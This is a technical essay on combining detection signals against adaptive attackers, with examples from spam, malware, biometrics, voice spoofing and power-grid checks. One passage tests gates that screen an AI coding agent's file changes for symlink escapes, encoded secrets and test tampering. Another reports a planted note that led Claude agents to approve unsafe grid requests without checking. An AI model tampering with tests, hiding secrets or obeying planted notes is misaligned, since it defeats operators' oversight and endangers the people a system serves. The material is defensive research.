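For graded signals, the designer multiplies the weight by the reading at which the signal should block. A text reading of 0.80 adds 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 to the phishing filter's total, and the other two signals can go as low as 0. The text signal therefore has a veto at 0.80 only if the filter's threshold is 0.36 or lower. At that threshold, the filter would also block the bank's genuine password notice, which totals 0.39. If the signals have no lower limit, like the normally distributed ones in the previous section, no signal has a veto at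 any threshold, even if every weight is positive.

### A test on constructed cases

Zabolotnii compared the rules on file changes that an AI coding agent might propose. Three detectors reported whether a change reached outside the permitted files, whether it contained a secret such as a password, and whether it tampered with the software's tests. Half of the 174 cases were faulty changes, and half were harmless ones of matching kinds. Of the 87 faulty changes, 63 called for a block and 24 for human review. An agent might, for example, write through a symbolic link that leads outside its permitted folder, or hide a password by encoding it.

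The table compares an any-alarm rule with two versions of the weighted score. The vendor's version uses the phishing filter's weights and threshold of 0.60. Zabolotnii chose the tuned version in hindsight, as the best of 114 settings.

| Rule | Must-block cases admitted | Review cases admitted | Harmless changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 0 of 63 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 87 |
| Score, vendor's settings | 56 of 63 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 87 |
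| Score, tuned in hindsight | 0 of 63 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 87 |

The vendor's version caught seven cases, all renamed test files that set off two detectors and so scored 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The tuned version used the same three weights in a different order, with a threshold of 0.05. It gave the same result as the any-alarm rule on every case, including the two false alarms, which were harmless encoded text that resembled a secret.

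The 114 settings combined six orderings of the weights with 19 thresholds. Thirty matched the any-alarm rule exactly, and agreement ended at a threshold of 0.25, as the proposition predicts. The contrast between 56 and 0 therefore comes from one poorly placed threshold. Zabolotnii first ran only the vendor's settings, which made weighted scores look worse in general, but the wider search showed that this was wrong. Nobody had fitted the vendor's weights to file changes, so the 56 does not show how often real scores fail.

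The zeros in the table are partly in-sample. In an earlier run, the any-alarm rule admitted seven of the 24 review cases because the detector for test tampering missed certain ways of silencing tests. Zabolotnii improved the detector and reran the same cases. To test the detectors on cases that had not shaped them, he had an OpenAI model write 124 more. He gave the model the policy and a public description of the three gates, but not the code or any earlier cases or results.

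On these cases the any-alarm rule admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused one of the 45 harmless ones. The tuned score admitted the same 35. The vendor's version admitted 78. Zabolotnii went through the 35 individually:

- Two were errors in the test set-up.
- Eleven contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose.
- Six weakened a test in a way that the detector was never meant to catch.
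- Sixteen were failures within the detectors' own remit, out of 62 such cases (26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 38%).

Among the sixteen were passwords split across several lines and settings that switched off whole groups of tests.

### Missing detectors

The any-alarm rule and the tuned score failed together because they use the same three detectors. If none of the detectors fires, the total is 0, and no choice of weights or positive threshold can separate the input from a harmless one. Besanson similarly proves that a combination of his gates detects only the kinds of fault that at least one of them detects. He had already said that the gates could not detect wrong but plausible values, and when he planted such values in the data, neither the individual gates nor the combination caught any.

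This argument applies to detectors that do not respond at all. If several detectors respond weakly, a weighted score can still catch what gates miss, as it did with the moderately suspicious spam in the first table. Zabolotnii notes that his proposition does not predict how the rules behave with continuous or noisy signals.

All of his cases are synthetic, and nobody else can repeat the original run because the detector code is private. The blind test also did not test an adaptive attacker, since the model that wrote the cases could not submit a change, see that it failed and try another.

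### What evasion costs

An attacker with several ways through a filter will take the one with the lowest cost. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines a detector's minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any input that the detector lets through. Cost is measured from the message the spammer would most like to send. Each unit of change in signal i adds aᵢ to the total cost, because the change either takes effort or makes the message sell less well.

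In a weighted score, lowering signal i by one unit reduces the total by wᵢ and takes the attacker aᵢ units of effort. The signal with the highest wᵢ/aᵢ therefore gives him the largest reduction per unit of effort. He needs to lower another signal only if this one reaches a limit, and he then moves on to the signal with the next-highest ratio.

The crude phishing message has readings of 0.90 for text, 0.95 for sender and 0.85 for links, which give a total of 0.9025. Suppose lowering a signal by 0.1 takes the spammer 10 units of effort for the text, 4 for the sender and 5 for the links. One unit of effort then lowers the total by 0.0045 through the text, 0.0075 through the sender or 0.0050 through the links. He needs to lower the total by just over 0.3025. Reducing the sender signal from 0.95 to 0 takes 38 units of effort and lowers the total by 0.285. Reducing the link signal by 0.07 takes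 another 3.5 units and covers the remaining 0.0175.

The table shows what the spammer must give up to pass each rule when the gate thresholds are 0.80. The last column assumes the spammer cannot change the text, perhaps because a message that does not ask for the password is useless to them.

| Rule | Cost at these prices | Cost if the text cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 41.5 | 41.5 |
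| Sole gate on text | 10 | impossible |
| Any-alarm | 18.5 | impossible |
| All-alarm | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Lowering the text signal below 0.80 costs the spammer 10, the sender signal 6 and the link signal 2.5. The spammer must lower all three to evade the any-alarm rule, at a total cost of 18.5, but can evade the all-alarm rule by lowering only the link signal.

In the middle column, the weighted score is the hardest rule to pass because this message starts far above the threshold. This doesn't show that scores are generally harder to evade, since the example does not match the rules' false positive rates. The hijacked-account message already passes the score without further changes. The difference in the last column does not depend on these numbers. An attacker cannot pass a rule that gives a veto to a signal he can't feasibly change. The weighted score is only as hard to pass as before, because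 his easiest route never involved the text.

This also affects the choice of weights. If signals have no lower limit, the least effort needed to evade detection is the distance to the threshold multiplied by the smallest aᵢ/wᵢ, so one heavily weighted signal that is easy to fake makes the whole score easy to evade. The likelihood-ratio weights of the previous section depend on how well a signal separated past attacks from harmless traffic, not on how hard it is to fake. A signal may have separated them well because no attacker had yet had a reason to fake it.

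An attacker who doesn't know the weights can often work them out. Lowd and Meek assume that he has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and that he can submit variants. He changes the blocked message step by step into the other one, and the feature whose change flips the verdict must have a non-zero weight. He then adjusts that feature until the message barely passes. He varies each other feature until the verdict flips again, and from the size of that change he can calculate the feature's weight relative to the first one's. For continuous features, the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

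Exact learning is much harder when each feature is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But spammers don't need to know every weight to get a message through. If every change is equally bad for the spammer, an efficient procedure finds a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

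Secrecy does even less to protect an any-alarm rule over such features. Starting from a message that passes, the attacker switches on one feature at a time and notes which ones get the message blocked, so n queries reveal every gate. But he still has to get past every gate his message would trigger, and knowing where the gates are doesn't make that easier.

Real prices are less regular than this model assumes. An attacker who buys one stolen account improves the sender signal of thousands of messages. Lowd and Meek also acknowledge that attackers may be unable to build an input with exactly the features they want.

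### One strong signal and two soft ones

When signals vary at random, we can calculate how much evasion reduces the detection rate. In this example, three independent, normally distributed signals each have a standard deviation of 1. All three average 0 on harmless inputs. On attacks, the one strong signal averages 3 and the two soft signals average 1 each, so the likelihood-ratio weights are 3, 1 and 1. As before, every rule has a false positive rate of 1%.

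A gate on the strong signal alone has a threshold of 2.33 and detects 75% of attacks. The weighted score has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1) = 3.32 among harmless inputs, so its threshold is 2.33 × 3.32 = 7.72. Attacks have an average score of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, which is 0.99 standard deviations above the threshold, so the weighted score detects 84% of them. Adding the soft signals therefore raises detection by nine percentage points against attackers who don't adapt.

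If the attacker pads his inputs with innocent-looking material until both soft signals always read −2, they subtract 4 from the total. For the weighted score to detect the attack, three times the strong signal must then reach 11.72, so the strong signal must reach 3.91. It still averages 3 and reaches 3.91 in only 18% of attacks. The gate doesn't use the soft signals, so it still detects 75% of attacks.

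The attacker doesn't need to push the soft signals as low as −2. If he makes them look like those of ordinary harmless traffic, which average 0, the score detects 65% of attacks. The score does worse than the gate if he holds both signals at any constant value below 0.37. Readings as low as −2 might give him away, since only about one harmless input in 2,000 has both soft signals that low. A designer could add a check for such unusually low readings, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who matches the harmless average.

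The ranking changes if the attacker can remove the strong signal's shift but leaves the soft signals unchanged. The gate then detects 1% of attacks, the same as its false positive rate. The score detects 4%, because the soft signals still help a little. Both rates are too low to be useful. Relying on the gate makes sense only if the strong signal measures something that the attack needs and that the attacker cannot easily hide.

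### Limiting what the soft terms can subtract

A designer can use the soft signals without letting them cancel the strong one. The simplest way is to floor each soft reading at zero, so that positive readings add to the total and negative ones count as 0. In the example, the floor raises some harmless totals, so the threshold has to rise from 7.72 to 8.09 to keep the false positive rate at 1%.

| Rule | No adaptation | Soft signals held at −2 | Strong signal's shift removed |
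|---|---|---|---|
| Sole gate on the strong signal | 75% | 75% | 1% |
| Weighted score | 84% | 18% | 4% |
| Score with soft terms floored at zero | 83% | 62% | 3% |
| Maximum of the three signals | 65% | 61% | 9% |

The floor lowers detection by one percentage point against attackers who don't adapt, but raises it from 18% to 62% against those who pad their inputs. The soft terms now can't total less than 0, so a strong reading of 2.70 or more is always enough to block, because three times that reading is at least 8.09. In effect, the rule contains a hard gate at 2.70, and it can also block at lower strong readings when the soft readings are high. The gate used alone detects 75% because it uses the whole false-positive allowance on the strong signal, which lowers its threshold to 2.33.

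#### Huber's censored likelihood ratio

In statistics, *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) proposed a similar remedy for faulty measurements. To stop a single extreme factor from upsetting a likelihood ratio, it replaces any factor below a fixed lower limit c′ with c′, and any factor above a fixed upper limit c″ with c″. With limits of 1/10 and 10, the mistaken signal that subtracted 9.2 from the log-likelihood total in the previous section would subtract only 2.3.

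Huber proved that this test is minimax optimal, meaning that it minimizes the worst-case error over all distributions close to the assumed ones, such as those in which a small share of observations may come from anywhere. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) shows that the censored ratio has this property because it is the ordinary likelihood ratio between two altered distributions, one near the harmless model and one near the hostile model. These two are the hardest pair to tell apart, and a test designed for them does at least as well on every other such pair. Minimax reasoning is thus one version of the "further principle" that Neyman and Pearson said a designer needs when the alternative is not known in advance.

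But Huber wanted to prevent a few bad observations from overriding the majority. When an attacker pads his inputs, the soft signals are the majority and the attacker controls them. With three signals and limits of 1/10 and 10, an alarm from the strong signal can add at most 2.3, while the two soft signals can subtract up to 4.6. The forged signals could therefore still outweigh the genuine one in the censored test. In the worked example, censoring would hardly reduce their effect, because a soft reading of −2 subtracts 2.5 before censoring and 2.3 after.

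The floor at zero works better here because it is much tighter and limits the soft signals only from below. It corresponds to a lower limit of about 0.6 for each soft factor, and it puts no upper limit on the strong signal. A designer who also wants protection from a broken detector can cap each signal, but the strong signal's cap must be high enough to reach the threshold alone, or the strong signal loses its veto.

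Huber's guarantee also applies only to repeated observations of the same kind, a small share of which are bad. It does not cover three different signals when the attacker controls two of them. According to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), later sequential tests remain valid even when the contamination adapts to what came before. This validity concerns only false alarms, so the tests may still miss an attacker who adapts.

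#### Monotone rules

A rule is monotone if its score never falls when a signal rises. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses this property to prove that certain attacks cannot work. The paper first lists the transformations available to the attacker. A detector is robust against them if none can turn a program it blocks into one it passes.

Their sufficient condition has a short proof. Suppose the attacker's transformations never lower the measured features, and the detector's score never falls when features rise. Then a program that starts at or above the threshold stays there, however many transformations the attacker applies. The size of the changes does not matter, which is important for malware because nobody looks at the program's contents, so an attacker can add as much useless material as he likes.

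Most of the work is finding features that an attacker can only increase. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing an imported function usually requires the source code, which a criminal who rents his malware may not have, so the count of imported functions tends to go up. The share of a program's readable text made up of a certain character is a poor choice, because the attacker can lower it by adding other text. Sometimes a designer can repair a feature. If malware can lower the count of one system call by replacing it with an equivalent one, the designer can use the combined count of both calls, which cannot fall.

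Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotone rule on suitably processed features. The processed feature can be the original detector's own score, so the theorem guarantees that a monotone form exists but gives little help in finding one.

A weighted score with no negative weights is already monotone, and so is the phishing filter. An attacker using a hijacked account still defeats that filter because the account lowers the sender signal. Monotone rules prevent attackers from evading detection by adding features, but this guarantee fails once an attacker can lower a signal. Microsoft makes the same point about monotone malware models, which an attacker can evade only by removing malicious features.

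The protection matters most when a detector looks at thousands of small features, many of which count in an input's favour. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that linear classifiers and the first layer of many neural networks sum contributions from every feature they recognise. An attacker can therefore cancel out the malicious features by adding enough benign ones, without removing any. If the detector instead takes the largest value in each position, adding features can raise these values but never lower them. The later stages must also be monotone, or they could turn a larger value into a lower score.

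The drawback of a monotone classifier is that it can't count harmless features as evidence that a program is harmless. A digital signature from a reputable company can't offset a suspicious import, even when the program is legitimate. Incer and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* that their own detector lost about 13% of its detection rate this way. Herzog and colleagues argue that a model can avoid much of this loss if only the steps that combine the features are monotone and the interpretation of each feature is unrestricted.

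#### The maximum of standardised signals

A designer can also take the maximum when there are only three signals. The designer first standardises each signal by subtracting its average among harmless inputs and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a reading of 2.7 is equally unusual on every signal. The rule blocks an input when the highest reading reaches the threshold, which makes it the any-alarm rule with the same threshold on every standardised signal.

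In the worked example, the threshold is 2.71. Before the attacker adapts, the maximum detects 65% of attacks, 19 points fewer than the weighted score. Padding the soft signals reduces that only to 61%, because the strong signal produces most of the detections. If the attacker removes the strong signal's shift, the soft signals still detect 9% of attacks, which is low but the best result in the last column.

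The maximum treats all three signals as equally useful, but they aren't. A designer who expects the strong signal to be hard to fake can give it most of the allowance for false positives. With 0.9% for the strong signal and 0.05% for each soft one, the thresholds are 2.37 and 3.29. The rule then detects 74% of attacks, both without adaptation and with the soft signals at −2, which is almost as many as the sole gate detects. If the strong signal loses its shift, the rule detects 3%.

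## Experiments with biometric and physical sensors

In the worked examples so far, the attacker could set a soft signal to any value. Researchers who test face and fingerprint readers have often made the same assumption, and some have also built forgeries to check it.

A multibiometric system compares two or more of a user's traits with the records of the person the user claims to be. Each comparison gives a matching score, which is high when the traits agree, so it is a detection signal with its scale reversed. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) describes the fusion of matching scores as the most common kind in the literature, because commercial products make the scores easy to obtain. In biometrics, the false positive rate is called the false rejection rate. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who get in, or 100% minus the detection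 rate.

### Forging one trait out of two

When a system adds the scores from two sensors, an impostor can get in by forging only one trait. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the system accepts a total of at least 1.0. An ordinary impostor might score 0.2 on the fingerprint and 0.3 on the face, and be rejected. With a good copy of his victim's fingerprint, he might score 0.9 and 0.3, and be accepted with his own face. He would generally need to forge both traits if the system used an any-alarm rule, which accepts a user only when both match.

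Likelihood-ratio fusion can fail in the same way, because designers usually estimate impostors' scores from people who forged nothing. A near-perfect fingerprint score is very rare among such people, so it might be 1,000 times as common among genuine users. If an impostor gets that score with a forged fingerprint and his own face counts 20 to 1 against him, the combined ratio is still 50 to 1 in his favour. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, add that every extra sensor is also one more place to attack.

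Biggio and colleagues measured the effect in their 2014 article without making any forgeries. They used a public set of scores from 517 people, which had one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person for each matcher. They fitted a likelihood-ratio rule to 80% of the data and attacked it with the rest. They assumed that every forgery was a perfect copy, so they simulated a forged fingerprint by replacing the impostor's fingerprint score with the target's genuine score and leaving the face score unchanged. They simulated forged faces the same way.

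At a setting that rejected 10% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the face, and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that the combined system was no more secure than its separate matchers, but the face score did help a little against forged fingerprints. A perfect copy scores the same as the real finger, so a fingerprint-only gate that rejects 10% of genuine users would accept 90% of perfect copies, while the combined score accepted about 70%. A forged face, however, raised the combined system's false acceptance rate a hundredfold, and it would not affect a fingerprint-only gate. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated attacks ranging from ordinary impostors to perfect copies and found that fused systems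 were usually, but not always, more robust than single matchers.

### Fusion rules that expect forgeries

*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) proposed two fusion schemes that account for how secure each trait is. One uses fuzzy logic. The other keeps the likelihood ratio but expands the model of impostors to include those who have forged a trait.

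The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose half of all impostors forge nothing, a quarter have a perfect copy of the fingerprint and a quarter a perfect copy of the face. Let F be the ordinary likelihood ratio in the user's favour from the fingerprint and A the one from the face. The new ratio is

1 / [0.5/(F × A) + 0.25/A + 0.25/F].

For the impostor with the forged fingerprint, F is 1,000 and A is 1/20. The ordinary rule gives 50 and the new one gives 0.2. The new ratio can never exceed four times A, however well the fingerprint matches, so a bad enough face score blocks the user. Allowing for the attack in the likelihood ratio is enough to give each trait something close to a veto.

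The rule also rejects more genuine users. Someone with a good fingerprint who stands in bad light gets the same two scores as the forger, so the rule treats them the same way. To reject no more genuine users than before, the designer has to lower the threshold.

Rodrigues and colleagues reported that both schemes resisted spoofing better than traditional fusion. They too assumed that forgeries were perfect copies. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers made the same assumption in 2010 and similarly found that fused systems were vulnerable to a single forged trait.

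### What real forgeries score

*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) tested the assumption against actual forgeries. The fake fingers were made of silicone, gelatin, latex and alginate, and the fake faces were photographs and wearable masks. The forgeries' scores always lay between those of ordinary impostors and genuine users, but their position in that range varied widely.

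The number α measures how closely a forgery's scores match those of the real trait. It is 0 if the forgery scores like an ordinary impostor and 1 if it scores like the real trait. α is drawn at random for each attempt, with an average that depends on the technique. Alginate fingers and an older set of silicone ones averaged 0.08, gelatin 0.23, and latex and a newer silicone set 0.40. Masks and photographs taken without the victim's help averaged 0.38. Two sets of photographs taken with the victim's help averaged 0.78 and 0.91, so the perfect-copy assumption is fairly accurate for those. It is much too pessimistic for fingerprints, even though the victims cooperated by pressing their fingers into the mould.

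The fingerprint scores had a long upper tail, so a technique with a low average can still be harmful. Under the model, 36% of attempts with latex and the newer silicone fall closer to the genuine score than to the impostor's. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems*, a 2012 study with real forgeries, had already found that one forged trait can be enough to fool a system and that the worst case can be too pessimistic.

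The 2016 article then tested ten fusion rules against forgeries that had played no part in building the model. The fingerprints came from 500 fingers, with copies in materials such as Play-Doh and gelatin. The faces came from 50 people, with attacks by bent photographs, photographs with eyeholes and videos on a phone. Biggio and colleagues paired fingers and faces at random to create artificial users. They set every rule to reject 2% of genuine users:

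| Rule | No forgery | Real fake fingerprint | Real fake face | Simulated strong fingerprint | Simulated strong face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| Weighted sum with trained weights | 0.0% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 33.7% | 42.0% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
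| Trained non-linear classifier | 0.0% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 46.1% | 56.7% |
| Likelihood ratio expecting perfect copies | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 47.4% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood ratio expecting any score equally | 0.1% | 47.4% | 5.2% | 45.9% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood ratio expecting realistic copies | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 43.0% |
| Non-linear classifier expecting realistic copies | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 25.0% | 30.7% |

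The minimum rule uses the lower of the two scores, so it is an any-alarm rule. It came last by a wide margin against fake fingerprints because the 2% limit requires it to keep almost all genuine users. That takes a low threshold, and the face matcher was the weaker of the two. Impostors with a fake finger must still pass with their own faces, and 53.5% of them did, so more than half of all impostors' faces must have reached the threshold. When one trait is forged, an any-alarm rule protects only as well as its check on the other trait. This test used the same threshold for both traits, though, and a designer who tuned them separately might do better.

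At this setting, the rules that expect forgeries were only slightly less accurate when there was no attack. The largest increase in false acceptances was from 0.0% to 0.4%. But their protection against attacks was disappointing. The rule that expects perfect copies accepted 49.8% of actual fake fingerprints, compared with 37.8% for the plain likelihood ratio, probably because it rejects genuine users in bad light, which forces the threshold down. Preparing for realistic copies helped more, but the classifier that did best against fake fingerprints did worst against fake faces.

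Assuming that half of all impostors forge nothing and the rest are split equally between fake fingerprints and fake faces, the product of the two scores, which needs no training, had the lowest average false acceptance rate for the real forgeries, at 7.1%. Most of the differences in these rates are small compared with the variation between test runs, where the standard deviation for fake fingerprints ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points.

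Some systems read the traits one after another instead of together. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* tested both arrangements with actual forgeries of faces and fingers and found that a single forged trait could defeat either. The serial arrangement could still offer a good trade-off when the time per check is also considered.

### Is it his voice, and is it a live voice?

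Face and fingerprint matchers both check whether the user is the person he claims to be. A bank that identifies callers by voice needs a second check, since software can clone a voice from recordings. The voice match compares the caller with the enrolled customer, and the spoofing check judges whether the speech comes from a living person. A good clone matches the customer's voice almost by definition, so a high match score is no evidence against cloning. If the system adds the two scores, however, a high match score can offset a failed spoofing check.

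Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, work out where the sum goes wrong. There are three possibilities, namely the customer, another live person and a spoof. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally costly, the system should accept a call when

P(customer) > P(other person) + P(spoof).

Adding the two log-likelihood ratios amounts to a different condition:

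P(customer)² > P(other person) × P(spoof).

In the paper's example, the caller is the customer with probability 0.30, another live person with probability 0.65 and a spoof with probability 0.05. The product of the last two probabilities is 0.0325, which is less than 0.30² = 0.09, so the sum accepts a caller who is probably someone else. Swapping those two probabilities leaves the product unchanged, so the sum would also accept a caller who is a spoof with probability 0.65.

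The best rule is

−log[(1 − ρ) e^(−V) + ρ e^(−C)],

where V is the log-likelihood ratio from the voice match, C the one from the spoofing check, and ρ the share of spoofs among all calls that the system should reject. With ρ at 0.5, take a clone with an excellent voice match (V = 8) that fails the spoofing check (C = −3). The sum is 5, while the best rule gives −2.3. Even an infinitely good voice match could not raise the result more than 0.7 above C. The formula behaves like a softened minimum, for the same reason that an any-alarm rule did well in the theory when different attacks raised different signals.

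A cascade makes the same veto explicit by requiring a call to pass the voice match and the spoofing check separately. Like other rules built from gates, and unlike the softened minimum, it does not account for how narrowly a caller passes.

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of fusing the scores, using data from a 2022 public challenge. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent. Calibration means rescaling each score before fusion so that it approximates a log-likelihood ratio.

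| Fusion | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 20.46% | 2.73% |
| Sum of estimated log-likelihood ratios | 3.31% | 1.56% |
| Softened minimum | 1.44% | 1.43% |

Calibration made by far the largest difference. The raw sum failed because the spoofing scores had a much wider range than the voice scores and dominated the total, so its main weakness was the reverse of the one expected from theory. After calibration, the softened minimum beat the better sum by 0.13 points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that a straight line could already separate this data well. An older method that treats both scores as probabilities and multiplies them reached 1.55%. All the systems in the experiment fused their scores, so it doesn't directly compare fusion with a cascade. None of the attackers had adapted to the fusion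 rule.

### The same meter readings as a gate and as part of an estimate

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) makes such a comparison for a power grid, with attackers who tailor their attacks to the rule. Solar panels raise the voltage in nearby power lines, so grid operators cap how much power the panels may export. When someone asks to raise a cap, a safety check must determine whether the voltage will stay within 5% of its nominal value. Approving an unsafe request counts as a missed attack, and rejecting a safe one counts as a false positive.

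The usual check combines thousands of measurements into a state estimate, which is the set of voltages and flows that best fits them all when each is weighted by its accuracy. A computer model then predicts the voltage after the change, and statistical tests check for measurements that do not fit the rest. Much of the data about the solar panels comes from the panels themselves, through their manufacturers' cloud services, and few other measurements constrain it. An attacker who controls this data can therefore distort the estimate with little effect on the test results.

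Xia's remedy uses smart meters that the attacker doesn't control. The gate reads the four meters where the request should raise the voltage most, adds the predicted rise to each reading, and rejects the request if even one total is over the limit. An optional trial step first applies a quarter or half of the change and compares the result with the prediction.

Xia simulated 1,654 requests on a standard model of a grid with 26 solar installations. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each check approved in three cases: an attacker falsified all the solar telemetry, an attacker falsified only the telemetry of the installations making the request, or the grid's records contained an unintentional error. The last column gives the share of safe requests that each check rejected when there was no attack or error.

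| Check | All solar telemetry false | Requesters' telemetry false | Wrong phase label | Wrong line data | Wrong inverter setting | Wrong regulator setting | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 97% | 43% | 24% | 12% | 19% | 2% |
| Model and statistical tests | 95% | 39% | 42% | 24% | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
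| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Solar voltages read again, for consistency | 94% | 35% | 41% | 24% | 12% | 12% | 3% |
| Solar voltages read again, as gates | 82% | 21% | 29% | 14% | 3% | 1% | 18% |
| Smart meters, for consistency | 58% | 32% | 40% | 24% | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| Smart meters, as gates | 3% | 3% | 28% | 12% | 3% | 1% | 21% |
| Trial step alone | 94% | 39% | 21% | 23% | 12% | 14% | 3% |
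| Smart meters as gates, with trial step | 3% | 3% | 12% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 22% |

With two other kinds of mistake, a misreported capacitor and a misreported switch, the only unsafe approvals came from the model alone, which approved 44% when the switch was misreported.

Gates on the solar voltages hardly helped against the full attack, because the attacker supplied the same false values for the second reading. Independent meters were also not enough when the check only tested whether their readings were consistent with the estimate. It still approved 58%, because the attacker could keep the distortion within the meters' normal error. The approval rate fell to 3% only when each reading could override the estimate.

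These gates also rejected about a fifth of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary check. Every safe request in the test ended within 1% of the limit, and most of the wrongly rejected ones were very close to it. Adding meters reduced unsafe approvals but increased wrong rejections, the usual trade-off of an any-alarm rule. With one meter, the gates and trial step approved 19% of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, they approved 0.2% and rejected 37%.

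The fairest test matches the false positives. Xia compared the gates with a check that added the same four readings to the state estimate, and set both to reject 10% of safe requests in a development set. On new cases the gates approved 8.4% of unsafe requests and the enlarged estimate 31.9%. The four readings had to compete with many false ones of similar accuracy, and they removed only about a sixth of the attacker's distortion. This is compensation inside an estimate. (All the rules rejected somewhat more than planned on the new cases, 15–18%.)

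A third version kept the readings in the estimate but reduced the influence of all solar telemetry by multiplying its assumed variance by 256. It approved 10.4%, which is not reliably different from the gates' 8.4%. So the weighted estimate failed mainly because it gave the attacker's channel too much weight, which a designer can correct if they know in advance which channel to distrust. When only the requesters' telemetry was false, the down-weighted estimate approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the gates, because it could still use accurate telemetry from the other panels.

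#### An attack chosen for each rule

All these attacks aimed at the ordinary check. Xia next gave the attacker 18 candidate attacks and let him pick the best one against each rule. He knew the rule, its settings and which meters it would read, but not what they would show. The table gives the share of unsafe requests approved in a fresh set of cases:

| Use of the four readings | Rise predicted from reported output | Rise predicted from the operator's caps |
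|---|---|---|
| As gates, with trial step | 87% | 20% |
| In the estimate | 98% | 78% |
| In the estimate, solar telemetry down-weighted | 98% | 36% |

The gates almost failed at first. They took the current voltage from independent meters, but the model still calculated the expected rise from the output that the panels reported. The attacker claimed to be near full power already, which made it look as if a higher cap would change little. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the caps that the operator had set, which the attacker can't falsify. The gates then approved 20%, compared with 11% for an attack that was not chosen for them. Even an attacker who could see the readings got only 23% through.

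Wrong phase labels remain the gates' worst case. Each house connects to one of three phases of the supply, and if the records name the wrong one, the model puts the solar power in the wrong place. The meters are independent of the solar telemetry, but the model uses the same records to interpret them, so it misreads them too. In these cases, the gates approved 28% of unsafe requests, or 12% with the trial step.

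Xia's results come from one simulated grid, and the attacker could search only the 18 candidates. An attacker who could search beyond them might find something better, as the first version of the gates shows.

The study also had language-model agents handle the requests. Three Claude models with access to the smart meters but no gate usually read the meters unprompted, and none approved an unsafe request in full under the telemetry attacks. A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led one model to approve two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter and another to approve one. The gate stopped all three. When Xia offered the gate to two of the models as a tool, they used it in nearly every case, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations were cases that the gate itself missed.

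### Suspect sensors: exclude them or trust them less

The power-grid attacker controlled a known channel. In a network of many similar sensors, the designer may only suspect that some are Byzantine, meaning that an attacker controls them. The designer can exclude the suspected sensors, which is a hard decision about each one, or keep them and give them less weight.

In a hypothetical case, five sensors each report whether a signal is present, and each is right 80% of the time. A signal is present half the time. Two of the sensors have behaved oddly, and there is a 10% chance that one attacker controls both and inverts their reports.

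| Policy | Both suspects honest | Both suspects hostile | Average at 10% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude both, majority of three | 10.4% wrong | 10.4% wrong | 10.4% wrong |
| Keep both, majority of five | 5.8% wrong | 34.6% wrong | 8.7% wrong |

Exclusion discards two reports that are probably good, and on average this does more harm than the occasional attack until the suspicion reaches 16%. A soft rule makes this switch by itself if its weights follow the suspicion. The two suspected sensors can outvote one trusted sensor when they agree, but only below 16%; above that, the soft rule decides exactly as if it had excluded them. A designer who cares more about avoiding the 34.6% than about lowering the average may still prefer exclusion.

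The thesis *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* develops this idea, which it calls soft isolation, alongside a hard measure of each sensor's reputation. It considers a network of sensors with the error rates of this example, 46% of which are hostile. If hostile sensors always invert their reports, a randomly chosen report is right only 52% of the time, so the system has to learn from past behaviour which sensors to trust.

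An attacker may do better by lying some of the time than by always lying. Once the designer recognises that a sensor inverts every report, he can reverse the reports and learn as much as he would from an honest sensor, whereas excluding it would waste that information. An attacker who lies only some of the time is harder to recognise but does less damage with each report. The thesis therefore treats fusion as a game in which the attacker chooses how often to falsify reports and the designer chooses how to respond.

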